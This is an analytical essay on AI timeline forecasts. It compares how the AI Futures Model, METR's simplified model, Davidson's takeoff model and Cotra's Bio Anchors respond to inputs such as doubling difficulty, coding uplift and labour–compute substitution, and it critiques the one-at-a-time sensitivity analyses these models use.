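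One reader objected that this argument concerns only how capabilities translate into measured horizons, so a steeper horizon curve would be weak grounds for expecting an automated coder sooner. A developer replied that a very long horizon is direct evidence that an AI can do an automated coder's work. That reply works if the required horizon means the same thing whichever curve is right, which Kokotajlo doubts. He noted that choosing an exponential trend would change how he interprets long horizons, so he might also have to change the requirement. In that case, moving the factor to 1 while keeping the 125-year requirement overstates the delay.

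Kwa proposed using coding uplift instead, meaning how much AI speeds up programmers' work. He argued that even rough guesses about it count against the latest dates. Suppose AI had automated at most 20% of coding at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later (an uplift of 1.6 under his simple assumptions). If automation follows an S-shaped curve with that slope, it reaches 95% when the horizon is about 14 years. Even with a factor of 1, this should happen before about 2045.

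AI Futures Project replied that there was too little evidence about current uplift, or its trend, to justify a much narrower forecast. After discussion, both sides agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

### The 2026 updates

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, moved Kokotajlo's median arrival date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Kokotajlo had shortened the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5, after METR revised its measurements and new AI systems kept to the faster trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo had also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

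Under the formula with a factor of 0.9, shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brings arrival forward by about 11 months. With the doubling time at 4 months, cutting the requirement from three years to one brings arrival forward by less than two more months, compared with six if the factor is 1.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. With Halstead's parameters, the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He considers this overconfident and lowers the figures to 60% and 80%. The authors now assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, without a deliberate slowdown. Some of them had not assumed this before, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

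The larger change was to AI Futures Project's method, which now combines three forecasts, based on the time horizon, coding uplift and AI company revenue, and gives uplift the most weight. The project acknowledges that disagreement over the factor had led to vastly different predictions, and considers faster-than-exponential growth much less important for uplift.

The simplified uplift model shows why. It assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo puts current uplift at 2 (programmers work twice as fast), the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Each of the other rows in the table changes one of his inputs.

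| Input | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 18 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 | 33 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

Because so few doublings are left, making each one 10% shorter than the last saves only three months. The same change would save 30 months in the horizon calculation with a three-year requirement and a five-month doubling time.

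Current uplift is the most important input in this version. The table gives a range for it because estimates disagree. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because programmers who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees may well have overestimated the benefit.

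The ranking of parameters has changed since the December model. In that model, current uplift affected the coding date only through AI's small contribution to research, and the doubling-difficulty factor outweighed every other parameter. The factor now directly affects only the horizon-based part of the combined forecast. Some formerly minor inputs may also matter more, because the uplift version calculates the effective compute required for the automated coder from the automation curve instead of fixing it in advance. The curve's shape and its 105% ceiling can now affect that requirement as well as the path towards it.

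All three methods give similar dates, which the authors find somewhat encouraging, but this agreement is weak evidence that the doubling-difficulty factor no longer matters. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, which also use the same projections of computing power and labour. Kokotajlo says he guessed the parameters without working out the results, but Lifland had seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his uplift values. The evidence is weaker still because a forecaster who trusts only the horizon trend and sets the factor to 1 would still get a much later date.

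## Labour's share of AI research and substitution between labour and compute

In AI research, people come up with ideas and use computing power to test them. Forecasters disagree about how much labour and compute each contribute, and how well one can substitute for the other. In METR's simplified model, neither assumption changes the arrival date much as long as compute keeps growing. But both could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down once AI has taken over the research.

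### Kwa's inputs

In Kwa's model, software efficiency (S) improves at this rate:

S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

As before, L is human research labour, C is physical compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumes that AI does its tasks fast enough that they never delay the other tasks. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and a higher β makes further progress harder.

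AI's share of the tasks rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, and v sets the curve's steepness. Kwa states his range in terms of 1/v, which he calls automation slowness. Raising AI's share from 50% to 73% takes a 4.5-fold increase in effective compute if 1/v is 1.5, and a 67-fold increase if it is 4.2.

| Input | Range or path |
|---|---|
| Growth of S in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
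| Automation slowness, 1/v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | 25% to 50% |
| Labour's share, α / (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Combined returns, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Diminishing returns, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour, L | Doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Compute, C | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

Kwa draws the uncertain inputs independently from triangular distributions. In METR's research note, he gives the median date for 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. One of the AI Futures Model's developers thought the simplified model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that he was less certain overall than the model's results would suggest.

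Five months later, Kwa (2026) argued that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic. He inferred this from the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with him. If he is right, AI at Anthropic had already exceeded the range he used in February, which corresponds to an uplift of 1.33 to 2.

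### The sensitivity analysis

Kwa found that slower automation and faster diminishing returns delay the arrival date most, while the other inputs have modest effects. Raising β to 0.9 still gives a date in 2034. Slowness has to exceed 3.6, near the top of its range, to push the date into 2036.

The table shows roughly how large the effects are in years. Each date comes from a single run of Kwa's equations, with the other inputs at the midpoints of their ranges, so the dates differ a little from his medians. With every input at its midpoint, AI reaches 99% automation in early 2033.

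| Input | Date at low end | Date at high end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation slowness, 1/v | Late 2028 | Early 2038 | 9 years |
| Diminishing returns, β | Early 2030 | Mid-2035 | 5 years |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 | Early 2034 | Early 2032 | 2 years |
| Labour's share | March 2033 | December 2032 | 0.2 years |

Nearly tripling labour's share brings the date forward by less than three months. Kwa explains that labour is growing quickly because AI takes over more and more of the tasks, and compute is growing quickly too, so their relative weights make little difference.

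Let s be labour's share, and let g_N and g_C be the yearly growth of labour (including the effect of automation) and compute, in OOM. Their weighted average growth is:

s × g_N + (1 − s) × g_C

Changing s changes this average only in proportion to the difference between g_N and g_C. Suppose research needs 4 OOM more of the combined input.

| Growth of labour and compute | Average at s = 0.12 | Average at s = 0.35 | Time to gain 4 OOM |
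|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.4 OOM a year | 0.412 | 0.435 | 9.7 or 9.2 years |
| 1 and 0.1 OOM a year | 0.208 | 0.415 | 19.2 or 9.6 years |

The disagreement about labour's share shifts the arrival date by six months when labour and compute grow at similar rates, and by almost ten years when their growth rates are far apart. Kwa's inputs resemble the first row, since labour grows by about 0.5 OOM in 2026 and compute by 0.4 in the midpoint run.

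The way he fits the model to the present also limits the effect, because software efficiency grows fivefold a year in January 2026 whatever the value of s. A forecaster who gives labour less weight must therefore attribute more of current progress to compute, and the choice of s affects only how the growth rate changes after that date.

There is little direct evidence about labour's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals its share in an equation like Kwa's. It cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models, which is near the top of Kwa's range. It also notes that AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

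### Slight complements or Cobb–Douglas

Kwa multiplies labour and compute, each raised to a fixed power. This is a Cobb–Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1. The AI Futures Model uses the constant-elasticity function described earlier, with a median ρ of −0.15. That gives an elasticity of 0.87, so labour and compute are slight complements, and a large surplus of one is worth a little less than under Cobb–Douglas.

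When Kwa asked Lifland why he hadn't used Cobb–Douglas, Lifland replied that it implies infinite progress if compute is infinite and labour stays constant, which he found implausible. Kwa was less troubled by this because he thought developers with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and then within months find algorithms that humans would need billions of years to find with today's compute.

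His more practical argument is that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over this period. In simulations that reach 99% automation around 2034, it barely changes. The next table shows how much research input rises when labour grows but compute stays fixed, assuming labour's share is 0.235 today, the midpoint of Kwa's range. The outer columns use two estimates of the elasticity discussed below, with the lower one rounded up to zero.

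| Growth of labour relative to compute | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.87 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6-fold | 1 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.32 |
| Tenfold | 1 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Hundredfold | 1 | 2.3 | 3 | 13 |
| Millionfold | 1 | 4.6 | 26 | 94,000 |

In the midpoint run, labour grows about 740-fold by the arrival date and compute about 280-fold, so the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of 2.6. At that ratio, Kwa's choice and the AI Futures Model's differ by about 1%. Even if labour and compute were perfect complements (an elasticity of zero), 99% automation would come only about two months later, because the pace would depend on compute alone, which grows almost as fast as labour.

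The choice matters more if automation is fast. With slowness at 1.5, labour grows 29 times as much as compute before AI reaches 99% automation, which puts the result between the second and third rows. Kwa also notes that the fastest simulations are the most sensitive to the ratio. But these simulations reach the milestone within a few years, so a given percentage change in the pace of research moves the date less.

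One of the AI Futures Model's developers replied that the argument doesn't apply to their model, because AI can eventually do all the coding in it and labour can outgrow compute by much more than in Kwa's model. The developer accepted Cobb–Douglas as a reasonable approximation for Kwa's model, where people always do some of the work. A reader who added bottlenecks to that model found they delayed the date by perhaps two years, less than the reader had expected. That delay is still much larger than the effect of the elasticity alone in the midpoint run, so other kinds of bottleneck may deserve more attention.

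### How much survives the simplification

Kwa's model has 25 fewer parameters than the AI Futures Model. He left out the time horizon, the separate treatment of research taste, substitution between tasks and the possibility of full automation. He considers most of these changes conservative, meaning they tend to delay arrival, but the switch to Cobb–Douglas brings it forward.

Kwa's median is still in 2032. In December 2025, the larger model's developers had put the automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo) and early 2032 (Lifland). Kwa's milestone, automating 99% of AI research, takes more than automating coding, so I would expect it somewhat later. He concludes that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification.

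That seems fair for the central dates, although the two models share some inputs. For example, Kwa's compute path after 2030 approximates the one in the AI Futures Model. His model has fewer late dates partly because he replaced the input that produced them, the doubling-difficulty factor, with a fixed starting rate of software progress. His model also can't show whether the larger model's forecast of the step from automated research to superintelligence is robust, because that step depends on research taste.

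### Whether scarce compute would stop a software-driven acceleration

The elasticity matters much more in the debate over whether AI that can do the researchers' work could keep accelerating progress by improving its own algorithms, without any additional hardware. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes scarce compute as one of the strongest objections to this. Researchers need compute to test their ideas in experiments, so a million AI researchers may achieve little more than a thousand would with the same chips.

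In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) derive the conditions under which progress would accelerate without limit. They assume that AI can fully replace human researchers, compute is fixed, and the number of AI copies rises in proportion to software efficiency. The table restates their conditions in Kwa's symbols and compares them with his input ranges.

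| Elasticity between labour and compute | Condition for unlimited acceleration | Within Kwa's ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Never met |
| Exactly 1 | α > β | Met only in an extreme corner |
| Above 1 | α + ζ > β | Usually met |

If the elasticity is below 1, extra researchers can raise research input only up to a ceiling. Progress could then accelerate only if each discovery made the next one easier. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, enough AI labour can make up for fixed compute, and all of α + ζ contributes to acceleration.

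Before the arrival date, labour and compute grow together, so their ratio stays in the upper rows of the previous table, where the elasticity makes a small difference. In the scenario Whitfill and Wu consider, labour multiplies while compute stays fixed, and the ratio moves towards the bottom row. In that row, an elasticity of 2.58 gives about 20,000 times as much research input as one of 0.87.

Labour's share becomes important for the same reason. Under Cobb–Douglas, progress accelerates if labour's share multiplied by (α + ζ)/β exceeds 1, so raising the share from 0.12 to 0.35 makes the feedback almost three times as strong. According to a summary of the article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) makes a similar calculation from estimates for an AI company. With compute's share at about two-thirds, the yearly growth rates in the summary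 imply a return to research of about 0.96 when labour and compute grow together. If only labour grows, the return is about a third of that, or 0.32, well below the 1 needed for acceleration.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. The elasticity is the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. It is high when a company can easily replace people with compute, because the company will then buy much more compute per employee if compute gets cheaper relative to wages.

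Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. They then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Compute has become cheaper, but the largest models have grown so quickly that the cost of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. When they measured compute by the number of these experiments a company could run, they got an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean perfect complements.

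The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu estimated many of the wages from job advertisements and similar sources, and their employee numbers include people who don't do research. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024.

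This assumption is a particular problem for the lower estimate, because it holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant in every year and at every company. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. Even the figure for 2024 is in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The elasticity could change a great deal if the ratio rose or fell over the decade, but not if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout.

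The baseline estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, which is not clearly above 1. Calculating the price of compute differently lowers it to 0.89, almost the same as the AI Futures Model's 0.87. Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar in every test, but 0.89 is below 1, the threshold that determines whether an explosion is plausible in their model.

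Another objection is to assuming any constant elasticity over such a wide range. At an elasticity of 0.87, the formula implies that unlimited labour could raise research input at most about sixfold with today's compute. One critic imagined a company with the same computers but only one, very slow researcher. If that researcher applied the formula to his own situation, he too could conclude that billions of superintelligent researchers would hit a low ceiling. The ceiling depends on how scarce labour is at the starting point, which nobody has measured well. The critic thought it would be an astonishing coincidence if labour and compute were in balance now, given how much faster compute has been growing.

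Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute or, more cheaply, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) acknowledges that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to labour, but leaves this bottleneck out of its model.

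### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to avoid the elasticity altogether by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. They multiply three quantities:

1. The return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster
2. The effect of more capable AI on research effort
3. The effect of better algorithms on AI capability

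If the product is greater than 1, AI progress can accelerate without growth in compute or human labour. They set the return to research at 1 because algorithms and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks, and find that a tenfold increase in effective compute adds about 15 points. With these figures, progress would keep accelerating on its own if each additional point made research at least 15% more productive.

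The current effect appears to be smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which is about 9% per point over those 16 points and makes the feedback a little over half as strong as required. The true effect is probably smaller still, because research also needs compute, so a gain in people's productivity raises research output by a smaller percentage.

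Their equations treat each additional point of capability as equivalent to roughly 15% to 30% more copies of an AI researcher, and multiply that percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running those copies. Even at 30%, that share would have to be at least half to reach the 15% threshold. No company publishes the figure, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

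The authors therefore expect the feedback to strengthen, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. In a separate note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as very loose and say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming. The elasticity still matters because it determines how quickly the benefit of more capable AI falls as experiments run short of compute. Measuring the feedback today can't show how strong it will be when AI labour has grown a thousandfold.

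### If compute stops growing

Labour's share has a small effect on the arrival date only if compute keeps growing. The next table repeats the midpoint run with different paths for compute from the start of 2029, when growth in human labour also slows to 10% a year.

| Compute from 2029 | Labour's share of 0.12 | Labour's share of 0.35 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa's path | March 2033 | December 2032 | 0.2 years |
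| Grows 25% a year | Mid-2038 | Mid-2037 | 1 year |
| No growth | About 2100 | Early 2060s | Nearly 40 years |

If compute growth slows to 25% a year, the date becomes about five years later, and the choice of labour's share matters about five times as much as before. If compute stops growing, further progress has to come from labour, so a forecaster who gives labour little weight expects research to become extremely slow. The dates in the last row are too remote to be useful as forecasts, but the gap between them shows how much the original result depended on compute growth.

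A stall would also make the elasticity matter before the arrival date. If labour and compute were perfect complements and compute were fixed, research input could not grow, however many tasks AI took over. Software would still improve, but each improvement would take longer than the last.

Kwa recognises that his forecast depends on continued growth. He expects any reasonable timeline model to predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress "hits a wall" or people deliberately slow it. He uses "wall" to mean that growth in compute and human labour slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and AI companies run out of new ways to turn spending into performance.

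Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the forecast depend even more directly on compute. In their model, time horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. They applied the model to OpenAI's projections of its computing budget up to 2030. The projected slowdown delays long horizons more than short ones, because AI reaches the short ones while compute is still growing quickly.

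Algorithmic progress may be even less able to replace compute than these models assume. In Kwa's formula for AI's share of the tasks, a tenfold gain in software efficiency has the same effect as ten times the compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved much more for large training runs than for small ones, and illustrate an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if developers have enough compute to use them. In that case, capability eventually stops growing once compute does. If capability is still below the training requirement at that point, AI never arrives in the model, regardless of labour's share or the elasticity.

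## When the test hides an input's effect

Changing labour's share of AI research moves Kwa's arrival date by less than three months if compute grows as he expects, but by nearly 40 years if compute stops growing in 2029. A forecaster who ran only the first test would conclude that the input barely matters. A finding that an input has little effect always depends on the values of the other inputs and on which values the forecaster chose to test.

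### Inputs that matter only in combination

In Davidson's model, the arrival date is the later of a training date and a runtime date. The table uses two possible values for each date.

| | Enough runtime compute in 2030 | Enough runtime compute in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Training possible in 2035 | 2035 | 2035 |
| Training possible in 2030 | 2030 | 2034 |

If a model's forecast is the later of its training date, 2035, and its runtime date, 2030, moving the runtime date to 2034 doesn't change the forecast. If the training date falls to 2030, the same change delays the forecast by four years. A one-at-a-time analysis misses this because it never tests both changes together. It finds that the earlier training date brings the forecast forward five years and that the later runtime date has no effect. Adding those effects gives 2030, but the forecast with both changes is 2034.

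Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that changing two inputs together has a different effect from the sum of the separate changes. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, consider one-at-a-time analysis adequate only for linear models, where an input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Even the simple arrival-date formula is not linear in this sense, because a tenfold error in the training requirement moves the date by 2.5 years when effective compute grows by 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, but by only one year when it grows by 1 OOM a year.

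*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) uses geometry to show how little of the input space a test covers when it moves one input at a time. If the ranges of three inputs form a cube, with their central values in the middle, such a test reaches the centre of each face but never a corner, where all three inputs are extreme at once. Every point tested lies within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of it. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills 0.25% of the space. By the same formula, it fills 1.6% for the eight parameters of METR's simplified model and about 2 parts in 10¹⁶ for the 33 of the AI Futures Model.

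Those percentages may make the problem sound worse than it is. If the inputs barely interact, a forecaster can predict the model's output in the corners from the effect of each input alone. Moving one input at a time also makes the cause of any change obvious, and the model is less likely to crash. But this method can't reveal whether the inputs interact.

### The parallelisation penalty

In Davidson's model, the effect of the parallelisation penalty clearly depends on the other inputs. The penalty represents the progress lost when more researchers work at once, for example because they duplicate each other's work. The model applies it by raising research effort to a power before adding it to the running total. Ten times the effort produces five times the progress at a power of 0.7, Davidson's best guess, but only 1.3 times at 0.1, so a lower power means a larger penalty.

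One reader who reviewed the model around the end of 2023 argued that 0.7 was far too high. The reviewer cited a 2020 study by Tamay Besiroglu, which estimated 0.02 to 0.13 for machine learning, and a broader analysis by Sequeira and Neves, which estimated about 0.2. Rival companies and countries also pursue the same discoveries separately, and inexperienced investors fund projects with little chance of success. With the other inputs at their best-guess values, the reviewer found that lowering the exponent from 0.7 to 0.1 delayed full automation from 2040 to 2045. Another reader tried the same change with different settings and got smaller delays.

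| Other inputs | Arrival date at 0.7 | Delay at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 2027 | 2 years |
| The second reader's own values | – | 3 years |
| Best guess | 2040 | 5 years |
| Conservative | – | More than 5 years |

The delay in years is longest when the other inputs already make progress slow, but the order of the scenarios changes when the delay is measured as a share of the time left. Counting from the end of 2023, the larger penalty lengthens the wait by at least half in the aggressive scenario and by only about 30% in the best-guess scenario. A single figure from any one scenario would therefore mislead readers about this input's effect in the others.

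The second reader also doubted that the penalty should apply to all research. Suppose AI automates coding, which takes up half of a researcher's time. The same people now work twice as fast, with no new colleagues to duplicate their work, but the model applies the penalty anyway. If this objection is right, the exponent might need to be low while companies mostly hire more people and higher once AI speeds up the people they have. The model uses one exponent for both periods, so changing it affects both, and the delays in the table may be too long.

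### Inputs entered as single values

A forecaster can hide an input's effect before running any test by entering a single value for it. Cotra gave the training requirement a wide distribution but used fixed forecasts for the price of compute, spending and algorithmic progress. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected that her final distribution left out her uncertainty about these three inputs. The comment also gave a slower forecast for the price of compute, with the price halving every three to four years rather than every 2.5. It suggested that both corrections together would make the forecast later and so wide that it would barely narrow a prior guess of 10 to 100 years.

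Someone replied that the objection should raise the probability of AI by 2030, because extra uncertainty thickens a distribution's early tail as well as its late one. They also wanted someone to extend Cotra's spreadsheet to include uncertainty in the hardware and algorithm trends.

A rough calculation supports part of each view. In the first example of the arrival-date formula, covering 13 OOM at 0.56 OOM a year gave 2043. Growth about 40% faster (0.8 OOM a year) moves the date to 2036, and growth slower by the same factor (0.4 OOM a year) moves it to 2052. Uncertainty about growth therefore thickens both tails but extends the late one further. Effective compute actually grew faster than Cotra's fixed values implied, so the missing uncertainty mattered in the early tail.

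Cotra varied these inputs in her conservative and aggressive scenarios, and the conservative one had a median of about 2100. But she kept those scenarios separate from her main forecast, so they didn't widen it. An analysis of which inputs caused the spread of dates in the main forecast would have attributed none of it to hardware prices, because that forecast didn't vary them.

### Ranges that are too narrow

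Entering a range solves this problem only if the range is wide enough. In 2022, Cotra's halving times for the training requirement went up to 3.5 years, while the median superforecaster's was 1.6 years. With 13 OOM left and hardware and spending adding 0.45 OOM a year, moving from 3.5 to 1.6 years would have brought the arrival date forward by about four years, if we ignore Cotra's ceiling on algorithmic gains. Algorithms actually improved threefold a year, a halving time of under eight months, which would bring the date forward by another six years. A test across that range would have found only a moderate effect because both Cotra and the superforecasters had underestimated the same trend.

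The width of an input's range also affects how important it looks beside the others, because its contribution to the variance grows with the square of that width. In the earlier example, two independent inputs give the date standard deviations of eight and two years, so the second accounts for 6% of the variance. If the second input's true range is twice as wide as the range tested, it accounts for 20%.

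Saltelli and colleagues warn that modellers may "massage" the input ranges, because ranges that reflect the real uncertainty can make the output too vague to be useful. They recommend checking whether anyone has inflated or deflated them. In AI timelines, a forecaster who wants a confident date can narrow a range, and a critic who thinks one input determines the date can widen that input's range until the results support that view.

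### Inputs that vary together

One-at-a-time analysis also assumes that one input can change while the others stay fixed. In Davidson's model, though, a low training requirement goes with a small FLOP gap. At the rough growth rates used earlier for that model, cutting the requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³³ FLOP brings arrival forward by nine years if the gap stays at 4 OOM, but by about seven years if the gap shrinks to 3 OOM, as Davidson assumes for that requirement. His random simulations include this link, but his ranking of the inputs doesn't, because he held the gap fixed while he changed the requirement.

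Here the link makes the requirement matter less, but hardware and algorithms could be linked in a way that makes both matter more. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* was followed by an exchange between its author and Karnofsky, who agreed that a forecaster who lowers the hardware trend shouldn't leave everything else unchanged. They differed over the direction of the change. Slower hardware progress puts more pressure on researchers to find better algorithms but leaves them less compute for experiments, and the author expected the reduction in compute to be important.

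The disagreement can matter more than the hardware trend. Suppose developers are 15 orders of magnitude (OOM) short of the effective compute they need, and effective compute grows by 0.4 OOM a year, of which hardware supplies 0.12 OOM.

| If hardware progress halves and algorithmic progress … | Delay |
|---|---|
| speeds up by the same amount | None |
| stays the same | 7 years |
| slows by the same amount | 16 years |

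Testing hardware alone gives the result in the middle row. That result is correct only if the two trends are independent, and neither side of the exchange believed they were.

### Factors with no input

A sensitivity test can't vary something the model leaves out. The reviewer who questioned the parallelisation penalty also noted that Davidson's formula for effective compute has no term for the quality of training data. If companies ran short of good data, or lost lawsuits over the data they had, none of the model's settings would directly represent the setback.

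The reviewer's other example was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips. The reviewer thought that losing TSMC would delay AI by about 20 months, the time another company would need to catch up. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Taken at face value, these figures give an average delay of eight months, but in most futures there is no delay, and in the rest it is 20 months, or much longer if rebuilding goes badly.

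Some omissions matter only for late dates. A reader from the chip industry, responding to the comment on Cotra's draft, pointed out that the cost of a leading chip factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy doubles about every 25. At those rates, one factory would cost the world's entire annual output by about 2080. If price-performance had been doubling every 3.5 years because of this spending, holding the spending to a constant share of the economy would stretch the doubling time to around 20 years. Another reader replied that newer factories also produce much more, so the cost per chip has stayed fairly steady. The argument hardly matters for arrival in the 2030s, but it affects whether the hardware trend can continue at all in the second half of the century. Varying the doubling time by a year or so is far too small a change to cover that possibility.

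*sensobol* (Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues, 2021), a paper introducing software for sensitivity analysis, describes the uncertainty that such tests measure as a property of the model rather than of reality. Better tests can account for interactions between inputs, but not for inputs missing from the model.

### Variance-based indices

To detect interactions, a forecaster has to vary all the inputs together and then work out how much each contributed. Let T be the arrival date and X one of the inputs. The first-order index of X is:

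S = Var(E[T | X]) / Var(T)

To estimate the index for an input X, the forecaster runs the model thousands of times with every input drawn at random, sorts the runs into narrow bins by the value of X, and averages the arrival dates in each bin. The index is the variance of those averages divided by the variance of all the dates. It gives the share of the variance in arrival dates that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the true value of X.

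The total-effect index reverses the question:

S_total = E[Var(T | all inputs except X)] / Var(T)

The total-effect index of X is the share of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except X. It includes the effect of X alone and its interactions with other inputs. Any difference between this index and X's first-order index comes from those interactions, so if the two are equal, X doesn't interact with other inputs. When the inputs are independent, their first-order indices add up to 1 only if the model has no interactions.

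In the example with a training date and a runtime date, suppose the runtime date is 2030 or 2034 with equal probability and the training date is 2030 or 2035.

| Chance that training is possible in 2030 | Input | First-order index | Total-effect index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Training date | 53% | 76% |
| 50% | Runtime date | 24% | 47% |
| 10% | Training date | 67% | 97% |
| 10% | Runtime date | 3% | 33% |

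In the bottom row, the runtime date looks negligible by its first-order index of 3%, because nine times out of ten it makes no difference. Its total effect is ten times as large. Puy and colleagues explain that modellers use the first-order index to decide which input to study first and the total-effect index to decide which inputs they can safely fix. Someone who fixed the runtime date at 2030 because of its low first-order index would miss a possible four-year delay in the cases where training succeeds early.

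An interaction can also hide an input's effect by reversing its direction from case to case, so that the effects partly cancel in the average. Suppose AI research needs 4 OOM more of its combined input, and either labour grows by 0.8 OOM a year and compute by 0.2, or the reverse. Raising labour's share from 0.12 to 0.35 makes arrival five years earlier in the first case and more than one year later in the second. If the two cases are equally likely, arrival is less than two years earlier on average.

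### The tests that modellers have run

None of the timeline models covered here appears to have a published analysis with variance-based indices.

| Model | Published test |
|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Conservative and aggressive scenarios that change several inputs at once |
| Full Takeoff Model | A one-at-a-time ranking, alongside 10,000 random runs |
| AI Futures Model | A basic sensitivity analysis, plus settings that readers can change by hand |
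| METR's simplified model | The median date plotted against each input, with the others drawn at random |

Readers have also tested other models by hand. *Now this is forecasting* varies the settings of Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a forecast based on scaling laws (measured relationships between training compute and performance), to see how much plausible changes matter.

Of these tests, METR's is the best for finding how interactions affect an average date, because it varies the other inputs too. But it measures how the median changes with one input, much as the first-order index does for the mean, so it misses the same kinds of effects. Kwa found modest effects for most of his inputs, but those inputs could also have larger effects that cancel out or appear in only a few runs.

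Davidson's combination of random runs and a one-at-a-time ranking is also common in medicine and economics, according to Saltelli and colleagues' review of 280 highly cited papers from many fields. At least 57 of the papers, about a fifth, changed one input at a time in a nonlinear model. The pairing is odd because the random runs already contain most of what a better ranking needs. Davidson could estimate first-order effects by sorting his 10,000 runs by each input in turn, without running the model again.

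Total effects take more computation to estimate. The usual method requires N × (k + 2) runs, where k is the number of inputs and N is the sample size. With N at 1,000, that is 10,000 runs for a model with eight inputs and 35,000 for one with 33.

The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent, but Davidson's training requirement and FLOP gap are not. One solution is to calculate a single index for the pair, provided that the pair is independent of the other inputs. This index doesn't show which of the two matters more, but with inputs so closely related, that question may not have a useful answer.

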